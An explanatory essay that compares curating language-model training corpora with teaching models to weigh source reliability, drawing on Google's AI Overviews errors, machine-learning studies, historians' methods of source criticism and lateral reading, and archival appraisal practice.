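# Teaching language models to weigh the reliability of sources, compared with curating what they are trained on

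## What are the two ways to guard a language model against unreliable text?

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text continues. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, called its corpus, many of which are wrong or meant as jokes. Developers can protect a model from these documents in two broad ways. They can curate the corpus, which means choosing, filtering or rewriting the documents before training. Or they can expose the model to doubtful text and teach it to take account of the source, meaning the person, publication or site the text comes from.

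In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, a feature that puts a machine-written answer above the ordinary search results. One answer about how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, quoted by Fortune (2024), was to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". 404 Media, a technology news site, traced this to an eleven-year-old comment on Reddit, a discussion forum that Google was paying $60 million a year. The BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reported another answer, that geologists recommend eating one rock a day, which seems to have come from The Onion, a satirical site.

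In *AI Overviews*, a post from later that month, Google attributed the glue advice to sarcastic or trolling forum content. It also explained that the system first finds web pages and the model writes from those, rather than from training data alone. A cleaner training corpus would therefore probably not have prevented the mistake, because the model got the joke from a page retrieved while answering. Google responded largely by choosing better pages. It limited satire and humour, and cut back on user-generated content where that could mislead. Google says forums are often a great source of first-hand information, so using them less also means losing some useful content.

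Google's AI Overviews have since become more accurate. In tests that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times, they answered 85% of 4,326 searches correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Google says the study has "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

### What a model learns from, and when

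During training, a language model reads real text and, at each position, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

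Most developers do not publish their training corpora. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one in full, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpus contains 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens and academic PDFs 13.6%, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept about 3.15 billion, roughly one in eighty. Much of what they removed was spam or duplicates rather than falsehood. Even the remaining documents are too numerous for staff to read, so software makes nearly all of the choices.

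This long first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, and shorter stages follow. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on chosen material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general model that learns from a large set of radiological images. Developers may also reward answers that people prefer and penalise the others. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days and the later training about 9.

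Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question, which is how AI Overviews works. The documents may contradict one another or what the model learned in training, and researchers call either case a knowledge conflict. Early RAG systems mostly avoided the worst of these conflicts. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) points out that they drew on fairly small, already vetted databases, whereas an assistant that browses the open web has to cope with whatever is there.

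### Deleting, labelling and judging

A developer can delete unreliable documents before training, label documents during training, or prepare the model to judge them when it reads. Labelling, technically called metadata conditioning, is a way of teaching the model to weigh reliability, because the doubtful documents stay in the corpus. Like deletion, though, it requires somebody to record each document's source or score the document before the model sees it.

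| Moment | What the developer does | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Deletes or rewrites documents | A rule or classifier cheap enough to run on billions of pages | Useful text goes out with the bad; respectable-looking falsehood stays in; pages the model reads later are untouched |
| During training | Keeps documents and attaches a label, such as a web address or quality score | Provenance, the record of who made a document, when, and through whose hands it has passed | Labels are missing or wrong; the model picks up a source's style without learning how far to believe it |
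| When the model reads | Trains or instructs the model to weigh documents by their source | Visible information about the source, and a model that acts on it | The model repeats a bad document anyway; a poor site passes for a good one |

Deleting unreliable documents before training is attractive because it only has to be done once. A document that never enters the corpus cannot mislead the model in training, whatever users ask later, and nobody has to rely on the model's judgement. But the developer has to decide what to delete without knowing what users will ask. A hobbyists' forum may give terrible advice on nutrition but be the best source on why a certain dishwasher leaks. A model that weighs sources could in principle trust the forum about the dishwasher and not about nutrition. However, it would have to judge correctly every time, and anyone who wants to deceive it can keep trying.

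The strategies are compatible, and a developer who filters a corpus may well also train the finished model to be wary of web pages. The choice between them matters mainly for text in the corpus that is neither obviously spam nor obviously reliable.

### What prediction rewards

Much of this work is necessary because learning to predict text teaches a model only weakly to prefer true text. Suppose that 100 pages answer a question in otherwise identical words, and that 70 of them give a popular wrong answer while 30 give the right one. If the model puts probability *q* on the wrong answer and the rest on the right one, its average penalty is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.7. A model that put nearly all the probability on the right answer would have a far larger average penalty, because it would predict 70 of the 100 pages badly.

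Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether anything besides frequency affects how much probability a model gives to correct solutions. The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly, so a model that only copied frequencies would split its probability evenly. The score was the correct solution's share of the probability when compared with every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0%, while smaller models did not favor it. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size tested. It was below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings get more probability. A false rule constructed differently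 did get slightly less probability than the correct one, so consistency may not fully explain the results.

These are small models doing school mathematics, and 59% is a modest tendency. If the pattern carries over to ordinary text, scattered errors partly cancel out on their own, but a myth that many sites repeat in the same form does not.

Even a model trained on a perfect corpus would make mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model will still generate errors even if it fits its corpus well, at a rate tied to how hard it is to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays are a clear example because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Curation can remove falsehoods that a model would have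 copied, but it does not prevent these wrong guesses.

Inferring who wrote a text helps a language model predict it. Different sources write different things, so a good guess about the author improves the guess about the next sentence. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, and the text never stated which kind. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and found that its internal state halfway through an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first kind, the network wrote that kind's propositions 89% of the time.

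However, nothing in the encyclopedia showed which camp was right, so the network learned to match its predictions to the speaker without learning whom to believe. A model could accurately predict what a conspiracy site will print next whether or not it internalises the site's claims, that is, treats them as true when it later answers related questions.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model can learn truthful sources as a group, separate from sources such as InfoWars, a site that spreads conspiracy theories. This requires truthful sources, such as the CDC, the American public health agency, to resemble one another in how they write and what they agree on. The model can then carry its expectations about a source from one subject to the next. They tested this on artificial arithmetic, in which every equation was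 labeled with its source and every operator had a true and a false meaning. The model extended a source's truthfulness to operators it had never seen that source use when some sources were truthful about every operator, but not when each source was truthful about different operators. So the labels helped only when reliability in one area went with reliability in another, which is true of some real sources and not of others. Joshi and colleagues also note that the shared features might be only a formal style.

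### Quality, truth and reliability

That worry about style reflects a confusion, common in this discussion, between writing quality, truth and reliability. Writing quality is how clear, orderly and complete a document is. Truth is a property of a single statement. Reliability is how often a source's claims of a given kind are true.

The advice to eat rocks shows that an article can be competently written and still be false. According to Google, the satire had also appeared on the website of a company that makes geological software, and hardly any other page addressed the question. The company presumably knows a good deal about rocks, but a good record on geology doesn't make a source reliable on diet, which is why the definition of reliability has to include "of a given kind". A filter for good writing could easily have let the page through, and so could a quick check of the web address.

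9to5Google reported that AI Overviews later repeated the glue advice, this time drawing on news articles that had reported it as a mistake. A reliable source can contain a false sentence without asserting it, and a score for the source as a whole won't identify such sentences.

Quality filters, which score documents and discard those below a threshold, mostly measure something close to the first property. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. This filter favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. The team ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate highly and 7,700 from outlets rated poorly, and found no significant difference in their scores.

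Newer filters score text for educational value instead, and style affects those scores too. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to change only the presentation, not the information. Average scores rose under all three filters they tried. At a common threshold, about 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed even though their originals had scored too low. The model must have introduced some errors, but as far as it followed instructions, the pages became no more accurate. These filters are meant to select text that a model learns well from, however, and they can do that without measuring accuracy.

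Reliability is closer to what a reader needs, because a source's record is evidence about its next claim before anyone has checked it, though it cannot settle whether the claim is true. Historians have long had to judge claims from such evidence. They divide the task into external criticism, which tests whether a document is authentic, and internal criticism, which tests what an authentic document means and whether its statements should be believed.

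## How do historians judge a source?

In the nineteenth century, historians set out a written method for judging sources. Two of the best-known manuals are Ernst Bernheim's, published in German in 1889, and *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), by the French historians Langlois and Seignobos. Langlois and Seignobos observe that people tend to believe whatever they read, and that even historians often begin to doubt a statement only when they find another document that contradicts it. As a result, the least documented periods look the most certain. Only Gregory of Tours described the adventures of Fredegund, a sixth-century Frankish queen, so historians argue about them less than about the French Revolution, which hundreds of contemporaries described. Langlois and Seignobos advise historians to doubt every statement from the start and then look for reasons to believe it.

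### Is the document what it appears to be?

External criticism covers a document's author, date and place, whether its text has survived intact, and what its author copied from other people. A name on the cover is not enough to establish any of these. Forgers readily add names and dates. In the nineteenth century, for example, a forger called Vrain-Lucas supplied the French mathematician Michel Chasles with letters signed by Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene. Historians can therefore only presume that a precise attribution is correct, and that presumption is usually strong for modern documents and often weak for ancient ones.

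Historians first check a document's attribution against the document itself. Saint Bonaventure was born in 1221, so he cannot have written a poem that survives in eleventh-century handwriting. Forgers also tend to let modern words slip in, or to get the standard phrases of an official document wrong. The events an author mentions help date the document, which was probably written after the latest event he knows about and before the next one he would have mentioned. Then historians look for outside evidence. If nobody quoted a supposedly early medieval charter before the seventeenth century, and the only scholar who ever saw it had a conviction for fraud, it is probably modern.

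Nearly every scribe who copied a source made mistakes, and some added sentences of their own. A genuine work can also contain passages taken from another author. Einhard, a ninth-century chronicler, took some passages from Suetonius, who had written about Roman emperors seven centuries earlier, so those passages are no evidence about the ninth century.

Langlois and Seignobos admit that the results of this work are negative. It removes documents that would have misled historians but doesn't show how far to believe the rest. This makes it the part of the historian's method that most resembles curation, and it can go wrong in the same way, by throwing out good material. Langlois and Seignobos give the example of Jean Hardouin, who was so suspicious that he attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks.

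### The Donation of Constantine

The standard example of external criticism is the exposure of the Donation of Constantine as a forgery. The text purports to be a legal document from the early fourth century. In it, the emperor Constantine, whom Pope Sylvester has cured of leprosy, gives the popes Rome, all of Italy and the western provinces, along with the Lateran palace and the imperial insignia. He then announces that he will withdraw to Byzantium to avoid interfering with the pope. Hardly anyone doubted the Donation between the ninth and fifteenth centuries, and at least ten popes cited it to support their power.

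Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, attacked the Donation of Constantine in 1440, in a treatise that Christopher Coleman translated as *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1922). Coleman notes in his introduction that Nicholas of Cusa had covered part of the same ground about seven years earlier, and had covered it better. But Valla was the first to make effective use of changes in the meaning and use of words. Constantine's officials would have written the Latin of their own time, so later usage in the document is evidence against its authenticity.

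Scholars have since used the same method to work out when the forger lived. The full text uses *banda* for a military standard, where older Latin uses *vexillum*, and *synclitus* for the senate. It treats "consul" as a mere rank and includes satraps among Roman officials. Some of these habits seem peculiar to the papal chancery of the 750s and 760s, especially under Pope Paul I, and one passage closely resembles a letter Paul wrote in 757. The earliest known manuscript comes from a French monastery, and French writers were the first to mention the Donation. Coleman thinks this helps show when the Donation was forged but not where, because France led Europe in learning at the time and any such text was likely to turn up there.

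Valla had a motive, since he was secretary to Alfonso, king of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, who was in conflict with Pope Eugenius IV over territory in Italy. This would matter a great deal if anyone had to take Valla's word for something, but any good Latinist, including one who supported the pope, could check his argument about Latin usage. An interested party can make a good argument even though their testimony is weak evidence.

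The Donation remained useful after scholars knew it was false. In the mid-eighth century the papacy was breaking away from the emperor in Constantinople and taking over his powers in Italy. The forger apparently wanted a document to justify a change that had largely happened already. So the Donation is worthless as evidence about Constantine but very good evidence about what somebody, probably close to an eighth-century pope, wanted people to believe.

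Langlois and Seignobos point out that any written idea proves that someone had it. A legend is evidence of what a people believed, though not of what happened to them. When a poet describes golden gates, we can infer that gates and gold existed, but not that anyone made a gate of gold. A developer who deletes a false page from a corpus loses this kind of evidence. From that page, the model learns neither the false claim nor who makes such claims and how.

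### Does the statement deserve belief?

Internal criticism begins by working out what the author meant, which can be unclear because words change their meaning and authors joke. Langlois and Seignobos concede that no outward sign reliably reveals a hoax, because a good hoaxer avoids leaving one. Their only general rule is to suspect a hidden meaning when the literal one is absurd or contradicts something the author must have known. A reader could use this rule to recognize The Onion's advice to eat rocks as a joke, but only if they already knew that people shouldn't eat rocks.

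Historians next ask whether the author wanted to tell the truth. He may have had something to gain, for himself or for his party, church or family. Historians have to ask what he thought he would gain, which may differ from what they would have wanted in his place. Vanity and the wish to please readers or tell a good story also distort accounts. A rule sometimes requires him to write something false. The minutes of a meeting, for example, have to follow a set form, so they often contain small errors about the hour or who was in the room.

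Historians also ask whether an author was able to know what he reported, because an honest author can still be wrong. A junior official cannot report what ministers said in a secret council. Someone in the middle of a battle is too distracted to observe it well, and the number of deaths is usually a guess because nobody can see the total. Langlois and Seignobos think the most important question is when the author wrote down what he saw, and they treat memoirs from the end of a long life almost as second-hand documents.

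Most statements are second-hand. Even a general describing his own battle mostly repeats what his officers told him. His honesty is therefore not enough, and the historian also has to ask about the officers, and about whoever told them, until he reaches the person who saw the event. Old collections of Arab traditions make this possible by listing everyone who passed a report on. With most other documents, historians can't trace a report back very far.

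Historians ask these questions of each statement separately. Langlois and Seignobos complain that readers like to sort authors into trustworthy and untrustworthy and then believe everything the trustworthy ones wrote. A single deed of sale makes separate claims about the date, place, seller, buyer, object and price, and any of them may be false while the others are true. The American historian Louis Gottschalk later argued much the same, that an author's general record gives a starting estimate but each particular still needs its own examination. This rule is stricter than scoring a website, or even judging a source separately on each subject.

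Historians give very little weight to style when they judge a source. A sincere tone is easy to fake, and precise detail may only show that the author had a good imagination. Langlois and Seignobos go further and recommend being more suspicious of a statement if it is artistically effective, because readers trust talented writers too easily. A quality filter does almost the opposite when it scores a page higher for being better written.

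The result is a collection of single statements, each labeled worthless, doubtful, probable or of unknown value. Historians are supposed to keep the label attached when they use a statement. They delete very few statements, mainly those by people who could not have known anything about the matter.

### Admissions and incidental details

A statement deserves more trust if its author had no reason to invent it, and still more if it hurts the author. Historians call a statement that hurts its author testimony against interest. People lie to create an impression, so they seldom make up something that spoils it.

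But historians can easily misjudge what an author wanted. Charles IX of France declared himself responsible for the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572, in which Catholics killed thousands of Protestants. Langlois and Seignobos regard this apparent confession as a false boast. An Athenian who criticises Athenians may only be attacking a rival party. The rule therefore works only when we know what effect the author wanted and which group he cared about.

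Details that did not matter to the author are often more trustworthy. Gottschalk gives the example of an advertisement that promises a brand of coffee at an unusually low price from any reliable grocer. We may doubt everything in it except that the brand exists. Facts that the public could easily check are also fairly reliable, at least when the author cared about being caught. Facts that surprised the author are fairly reliable too, because people rarely report something contrary to their expectations unless they saw it. Here too the historian has to know the author, because a writer who believes in miracles is not surprised by one.

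### Counting witnesses

Counting the documents that agree can mislead, because some may be copies of others. Langlois and Seignobos illustrate this with manuscripts. Suppose that twenty copies of a lost text survive, eighteen with one wording and two with another. If seventeen of the eighteen were copied from the remaining one, the majority wording has only one witness. Likewise, three chroniclers who describe an event in the same way count as one witness if two of them copied the third, or if all three used the same earlier account.

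Shared mistakes are the best evidence of copying, because people who write independently don't make the same errors in the same places. Examiners detect cheating the same way. Independent observers also notice different things and describe them in different words, so two accounts that give the same details in the same order probably have a common origin. A looser match is worth more, because when two accounts differ in most respects, the few points they agree on are probably true.

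Langlois and Seignobos hold that agreement between two accounts proves nothing until someone has shown that the accounts are independent. They regard observations as certainly independent only when they are by different authors, in different documents, who belonged to different groups and worked under different conditions. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much each further witness adds, but only after someone has established how many independent witnesses there are. That may well be harder than the calculation on the web, where sites constantly copy one another.

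Even many independent witnesses are not always enough. Langlois and Seignobos point out that thousands of people claimed to have seen the devil, while no surviving text is by a contemporary who claimed to have seen Pisistratus, an early ruler of Athens. Historians still accept that Pisistratus existed but reject the devil, because the devil's existence would conflict with everything the sciences have established. Judging a source therefore depends partly on what the reader already knows about the world.

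### How historians and students read

Wineburg (1991), in *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, studied what historians actually do when they read sources, rather than what manuals recommend. He asked eight historians and eight high-school students to think aloud as they read eight documents about the fighting at Lexington, Massachusetts, that opened the American Revolution in April 1775. The documents included eyewitness accounts, a passage from a school textbook and an excerpt from a novel. The students had taken four years of history and had excellent grades.

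The historians looked at where a document came from before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students. Wineburg called this habit sourcing. *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites* (Baron, 2012) lists it as one of three habits that Wineburg considered basic to historical understanding. Another is corroboration, which means comparing documents with one another.

Wineburg also asked everyone to rank the documents by trustworthiness, and reported the results in an article for the American Historical Association (1992). The average correlation between rankings was 0.65 among the historians and 0.14 among the students, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. All eight historians ranked a British officer's diary first or second, but no student ranked it that high. The officer had admitted losing control of his troops, so this was testimony against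 his own interest.

The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel. The textbook's author wrote that the colonists stood their ground, which contradicted the eyewitness accounts from both sides. Three students ranked the textbook at or near the top, and one described it as "straight information".

Knowing more about the period does not fully explain this. Half of the historians specialised in other subjects, and those four averaged 35% on a quiz about the Revolution. Two of the students beat one of the historians. But a lack of background knowledge did cause mistakes. A historian of Japan decided that Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, was a snob because he called the colonists "peasants" in his diary. Wineburg points out that the word could be an insult or simply mean people who worked the land, so Stiles's attitude remains unclear.

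A historian reading a late document came across the claim that the colonists had lined up in "regular order". He remembered an earlier description of their formation, but not where he had read it. When he turned back and saw that it came from the novel, he burst out laughing and said, "Forget it!" A student who had been suspicious of the same novel never made that check, and parts of it ended up in his understanding of the battle. A model that trains on text without labels could easily make the student's mistake, since it may learn a claim without learning where the claim came from.

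The study included only sixteen people, and Wineburg deliberately chose documents that gave no right answer. The results therefore show that historians judge sources consistently, using habits the students mostly lacked, but not that the historians' judgments were correct.

### Leaving the page

In a later study, *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) were able to score the answers. They watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and twenty-five Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. Participants could go anywhere on the internet and had up to five or ten minutes per task. The participants' average scores were as follows.

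| Task | Maximum | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the American College of Pediatricians' site | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judge the American Academy of Pediatrics' site | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Judge minimumwage.com and find who is behind it | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Find who paid for a lawsuit about teachers' tenure | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The two medical organisations have similar names. The Academy is the main American professional body for children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The College is a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians could not decide between them, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

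The College's page on bullying had an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references, and seven of the ten historians mentioned the references. One concluded from them that the site was trustworthy. These historians read carefully, but they examined features the College had chosen to display. The fact-checkers left the page after 32 seconds on average and searched for what other people had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader moves across browser tabs instead of down the page.

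The site about the minimum wage shows why close reading alone is not enough. It presents itself as a project of a nonpartisan research institute, but Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute. Neither website mentioned the firm, so readers could not have discovered its role from their text alone. All ten fact-checkers found the connection, compared with six historians and 40% of the students.

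The fact-checkers were sometimes slower than the students. In the task about the lawsuit, the students took 1 minute 42 seconds on average to find the name of the funder, and the fact-checkers took 2 minutes 8 seconds. The fact-checkers spent longer choosing which search results to open and confirming what they found. One historian went to the primary source, as he had been trained to do, and spent nearly three minutes reading a court document that never mentioned the funder.

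Lateral reading has a precedent in historical method. Langlois and Seignobos had already told historians to look in other documents for evidence about the one in front of them. Historians who work in archives may get out of practice at this, because a cataloguer has often already recorded a document's origin. On the web, by contrast, a site's description of itself may come from people who want to mislead the reader.

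Lateral reading also requires judgment. A reader who leaves the page has to decide which other pages to believe, and the fact-checkers knew a great deal about news outlets and how search engines rank results. One historian who tried lateral reading searched for the name of the minimum-wage site and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. Close reading is still useful too. According to the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan, the fact-checkers went back to the original page after learning who had written it.

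The study was small, and Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that other websites might have given different results. Two of the ten historians also read much as the fact-checkers did. Still, the gaps were large. People can also learn the skill. Edutopia, another education publication, reports a trial in which students' scores rose by 71% after six fifty-minute lessons in lateral reading, compared with 25% for students in ordinary government classes.

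A language model that sees only the text of one page is in the same position as the historians who never left the site. Even if it reads well, it needs another way to learn about the source, such as a label, knowledge from training or the ability to search.

### Do historians really have rules?

The historian's method may be less settled than this account suggests. Historians agree on broad principles but not on specific rules of proof, and many do not follow the rules in the manuals. Langlois and Seignobos complained that their colleagues relied on vague formulas, such as calling an author "trustworthy". Nearly a century later, Wineburg found historians "tight-lipped" about how they allow for bias, and cited a handbook that appeals to a kind of sixth sense.

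Even the manuals disagree about how to judge a source. Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier's textbook *From Reliable Sources* (2001) condenses the work of Bernheim and of Langlois and Seignobos into seven rules. Under the first, historians may consider an event proved if all the sources agree. Under the third, they may trust a whole account if outside evidence confirms parts of it and they cannot check the rest. Langlois and Seignobos reject both ideas at length. If experts cannot agree on the rules, a developer cannot simply copy them into a filter or a set of instructions.

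People can judge sources alike without sharing written rules. The historians in Wineburg's first study had specialities ranging from Native American history to medieval Islam and received no criteria, yet their rankings largely matched. Langlois and Seignobos compare criticism to fencing, which takes longer to describe than to do, and expect their long lists of questions to become an unconscious habit. This suggests a model might learn to judge sources better from many worked examples than from a list of rules.

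But a shared habit can fail outside the conditions that produced it. Most of the historians who judged the medical websites had sound habits for paper documents, and those habits led them to trust a list of references. A model trained on one kind of text could fail on another in the same way.

Historians also depend on which documents survive. Langlois and Seignobos attribute this to chance, but the survival of modern records depends a good deal on archivists, who decide what to keep and what to destroy.

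## What can archivists teach about choosing what to keep?

Governments produce far more records than anyone could store or read, so archivists destroy most of them. Archivists call deciding what to keep "archival appraisal". They have argued for a century about how to do it, and some say they shouldn't do it at all. A developer who starts with hundreds of billions of web pages and can use only a small fraction has a similar problem. But archivists choose records for what the records are evidence of, and a record can be excellent evidence even if it contains many false statements.

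### Keeping records in context

Archivists agreed on how to arrange records before they agreed on how to select them. In 1898 three Dutch archivists, Samuel Muller, Johan Feith and Robert Fruin, published a manual of a hundred rules. To protect provenance, they told archivists never to mix one organisation's records with another's. They also told archivists to keep the records in the order the organisation had filed them, a principle known as original order. In *What is Past is Prologue* (1997), the Canadian archivist Terry Cook describes the manual as a major influence on the profession.

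These rules preserve evidence that no single document contains. If a letter warning about a weak bridge is in a minister's own file, a historian can argue that the minister probably received it. If an archivist moves the letter to a new file about bridges, the text survives but that evidence is lost. Web text can also depend on context. The Reddit comment about putting glue on pizza is probably easier to recognise as a joke in its thread than on its own.

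### Should archivists choose at all?

Sir Hilary Jenkinson, who worked at the Public Record Office in London, thought archivists should not select records. In his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), he argued that records are impartial because officials create them to get their work done, not to give later generations a particular impression. If an archivist picks out the important ones, the collection begins to reflect the archivist's interests. Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, quotes Jenkinson's complaint that selection introduces "an element of his personal judgment". Jenkinson also doubted that anyone could predict what future historians would need.

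Somebody still had to reduce the number of records, because the First World War had produced about as many as the Public Record Office already held. Jenkinson left the destruction to the officials who had created the records, and told them to keep enough that a successor could carry on with little inconvenience if the entire staff disappeared. Cook objects that this lets officials destroy the evidence against them, and names President Nixon as someone who would have benefited.

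Jenkinson's worry about personal judgment applies to any curated corpus. But his argument for leaving records alone doesn't transfer well to the web. People usually write web pages for an audience, and often to sell something or win an argument, so an unfiltered crawl is not impartial in his sense either.

### Schellenberg's tests

American archivists had too much paper to follow Jenkinson. According to Cook, the National Archives in Washington inherited about a million metres of federal records when it was created in 1934. By 1943 the government was adding 600,000 metres a year. T. R. Schellenberg, who worked there, set out criteria for selection in a bulletin, *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956). He argued that archivists should keep records for their value to people other than the officials who made them, which he divided into evidential and informational value.

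A record has evidential value if it shows how a government body was organised and what it did. Schellenberg (1956) bases this value on the importance of the activity that the record documents, and explicitly not on the quality of the evidence. A misleading report could therefore have high evidential value if it led an agency to change its policy. *Evidential Values*, a chapter of Schellenberg's bulletin, describes how records staff at the Office of Price Administration, a wartime agency that controlled prices and rationed goods, kept less than 1% of the files on its main programmes. They chose these from every level of the agency, from the national office to the local ones.

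Informational value concerns the people, places and events that a record describes. In another chapter, *Informational Values*, Schellenberg gives three tests:

- **Uniqueness:** whether the information exists elsewhere in an equally complete and usable form.
- **Form:** whether the record packs a lot of information into a small space and is easy to use.
- **Importance:** whether anyone is likely to need it.

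He advises archivists to leave importance until last, because nobody can judge it with certainty.

Under the test of uniqueness, a record's value depends on what other records exist, so archivists have to know what else there is on the subject. They may keep a dull list because it is the only one and discard a well-written report because three other offices hold copies. Developers apply part of this test when they remove duplicates, but a quality filter typically scores each page independently of the rest of the corpus.

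Schellenberg wanted archivists to preserve evidence so that later historians could interpret it again, and none of his tests depends on whether a record's statements are true. W. J. Wilson, a historian at the Office of Price Administration, had suggested that officials could destroy many files once someone had summarised the important information in a good narrative. Schellenberg replied that this went too far, because official histories reflect their writers' biases and abilities, and are often written too soon after the events. A developer who has a language model rewrite web pages and then throws away the originals takes a similar risk, because nobody can later check the rewritten pages against the originals for errors.

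Schellenberg did not believe that archivists could reduce their standards to exact rules, and he did not want them to be perfectly consistent. He pointed out that if archives judge differently, one may preserve what another throws away.

### Starting with the organisation

Later archivists disliked relying on what historians might want. The American archivist Gerald Ham warned that this would make the archivist a weathervane, turning with each fashion in historical research. In Germany, Hans Booms argued that archives should reflect what society itself considered important. He first hoped to learn this from public opinion, but later decided that archivists should study the organisations through which a society carries out its wishes.

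Cook developed a similar approach, called macroappraisal, which the National Archives of Canada adopted in 1991. Archivists study what a government body does, how it deals with citizens and which of its activities matter most before deciding which records to keep. The National Archives' successor, Library and Archives Canada, still uses a revised version, according to its *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records*, and puts the context in which officials created records ahead of their content.

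Cook's history of archival ideas leads up to macroappraisal, the method he designed, so it is not neutral. Tschan thinks macroappraisal only moves the value judgment from the record to the organisation. He cites Luciana Duranti, another archival scholar, who objects that the method assumes good provenance means good content. A developer who selects whole websites makes the same assumption. That assumption would have failed for the geology site that carried The Onion's advice to eat rocks.

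Archivists also document their selections. In Canada they write an appraisal report to support each decision about what may be destroyed. Without such a report, a historian who finds no letters about a subject can't tell whether officials never wrote any or an archivist threw them away.

### What machine learning researchers have taken from archives

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, contrast this care with the usual "laissez-faire" approach to collecting training data, in which developers take whatever is easy to download. They recommend a more "interventionist" approach. Their main example is WebText, the corpus of 8 million documents behind OpenAI's GPT-2 model. OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. Reddit's users, who were disproportionately young, male and urban, therefore effectively chose the corpus.

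Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at the Hoover Archives in Stanford, California, who select records in four steps. Committees handle the first two steps, and professional curators and processors handle the last two. WebText had only rough equivalents of these steps.

| Step | What the Hoover archivists do | Nearest equivalent for WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Decide which subjects the archive exists to document | Gather large, varied, good-quality text for a general language model |
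| Collection policy | Specify what to collect, what to leave out and where to look | Take pages linked from Reddit |
| Appraisal | Judge whether a group of sources fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic and what value it will have later | Require three net upvotes |
| Processing | Go through folders or documents, index them, and discard any that are irrelevant or too private | Remove Wikipedia pages and avoid certain offensive forums |

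The check on provenance in the third step is a form of external criticism. The archivists leave internal criticism to historians.

Jo and Gebru suggest that the makers of a corpus publish a mission statement, so that others can see what the corpus leaves out. They also propose a companion to WebText containing the English of Americans who seldom write online. Their main concern is fair representation, which may require different choices than reliability does. They do not test whether their proposals would make a model more accurate.

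In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) argue that developers already do appraisal, whether or not they call it that. When developers filter for quality, they decide whose writing counts as good. The clearest example in the paper is C4, a widely used corpus whose makers deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad words". A later investigation found that this failed to remove much harmful language and disproportionately removed pages that mentioned sexual minorities or used African American English.

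Many colonial archives contain hateful language. Archivists keep these documents, but they consult experts and members of the affected groups, then mark or annotate the offensive passages, add a warning and explain the context. This is much closer to labelling a corpus than to filtering it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An archivist can safely keep a dishonest document because a historian will later judge it using a record of where it came from. Ordinary pretraining has no equivalent step. Developers mix documents from millions of sites, usually discard the record of where they came from, and train the model to predict all of them. Archival practice therefore supports keeping doubtful text in a corpus only if the model can learn where the text came from and use that information.

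Deleting a page from a corpus is also less serious than burning a file. The page usually remains on the web, and a developer who regrets the decision can include it when training the next model. Developers can therefore be stricter than archivists. But web pages change and disappear, and Desai and colleagues point out that a training corpus could hold the only surviving copy.

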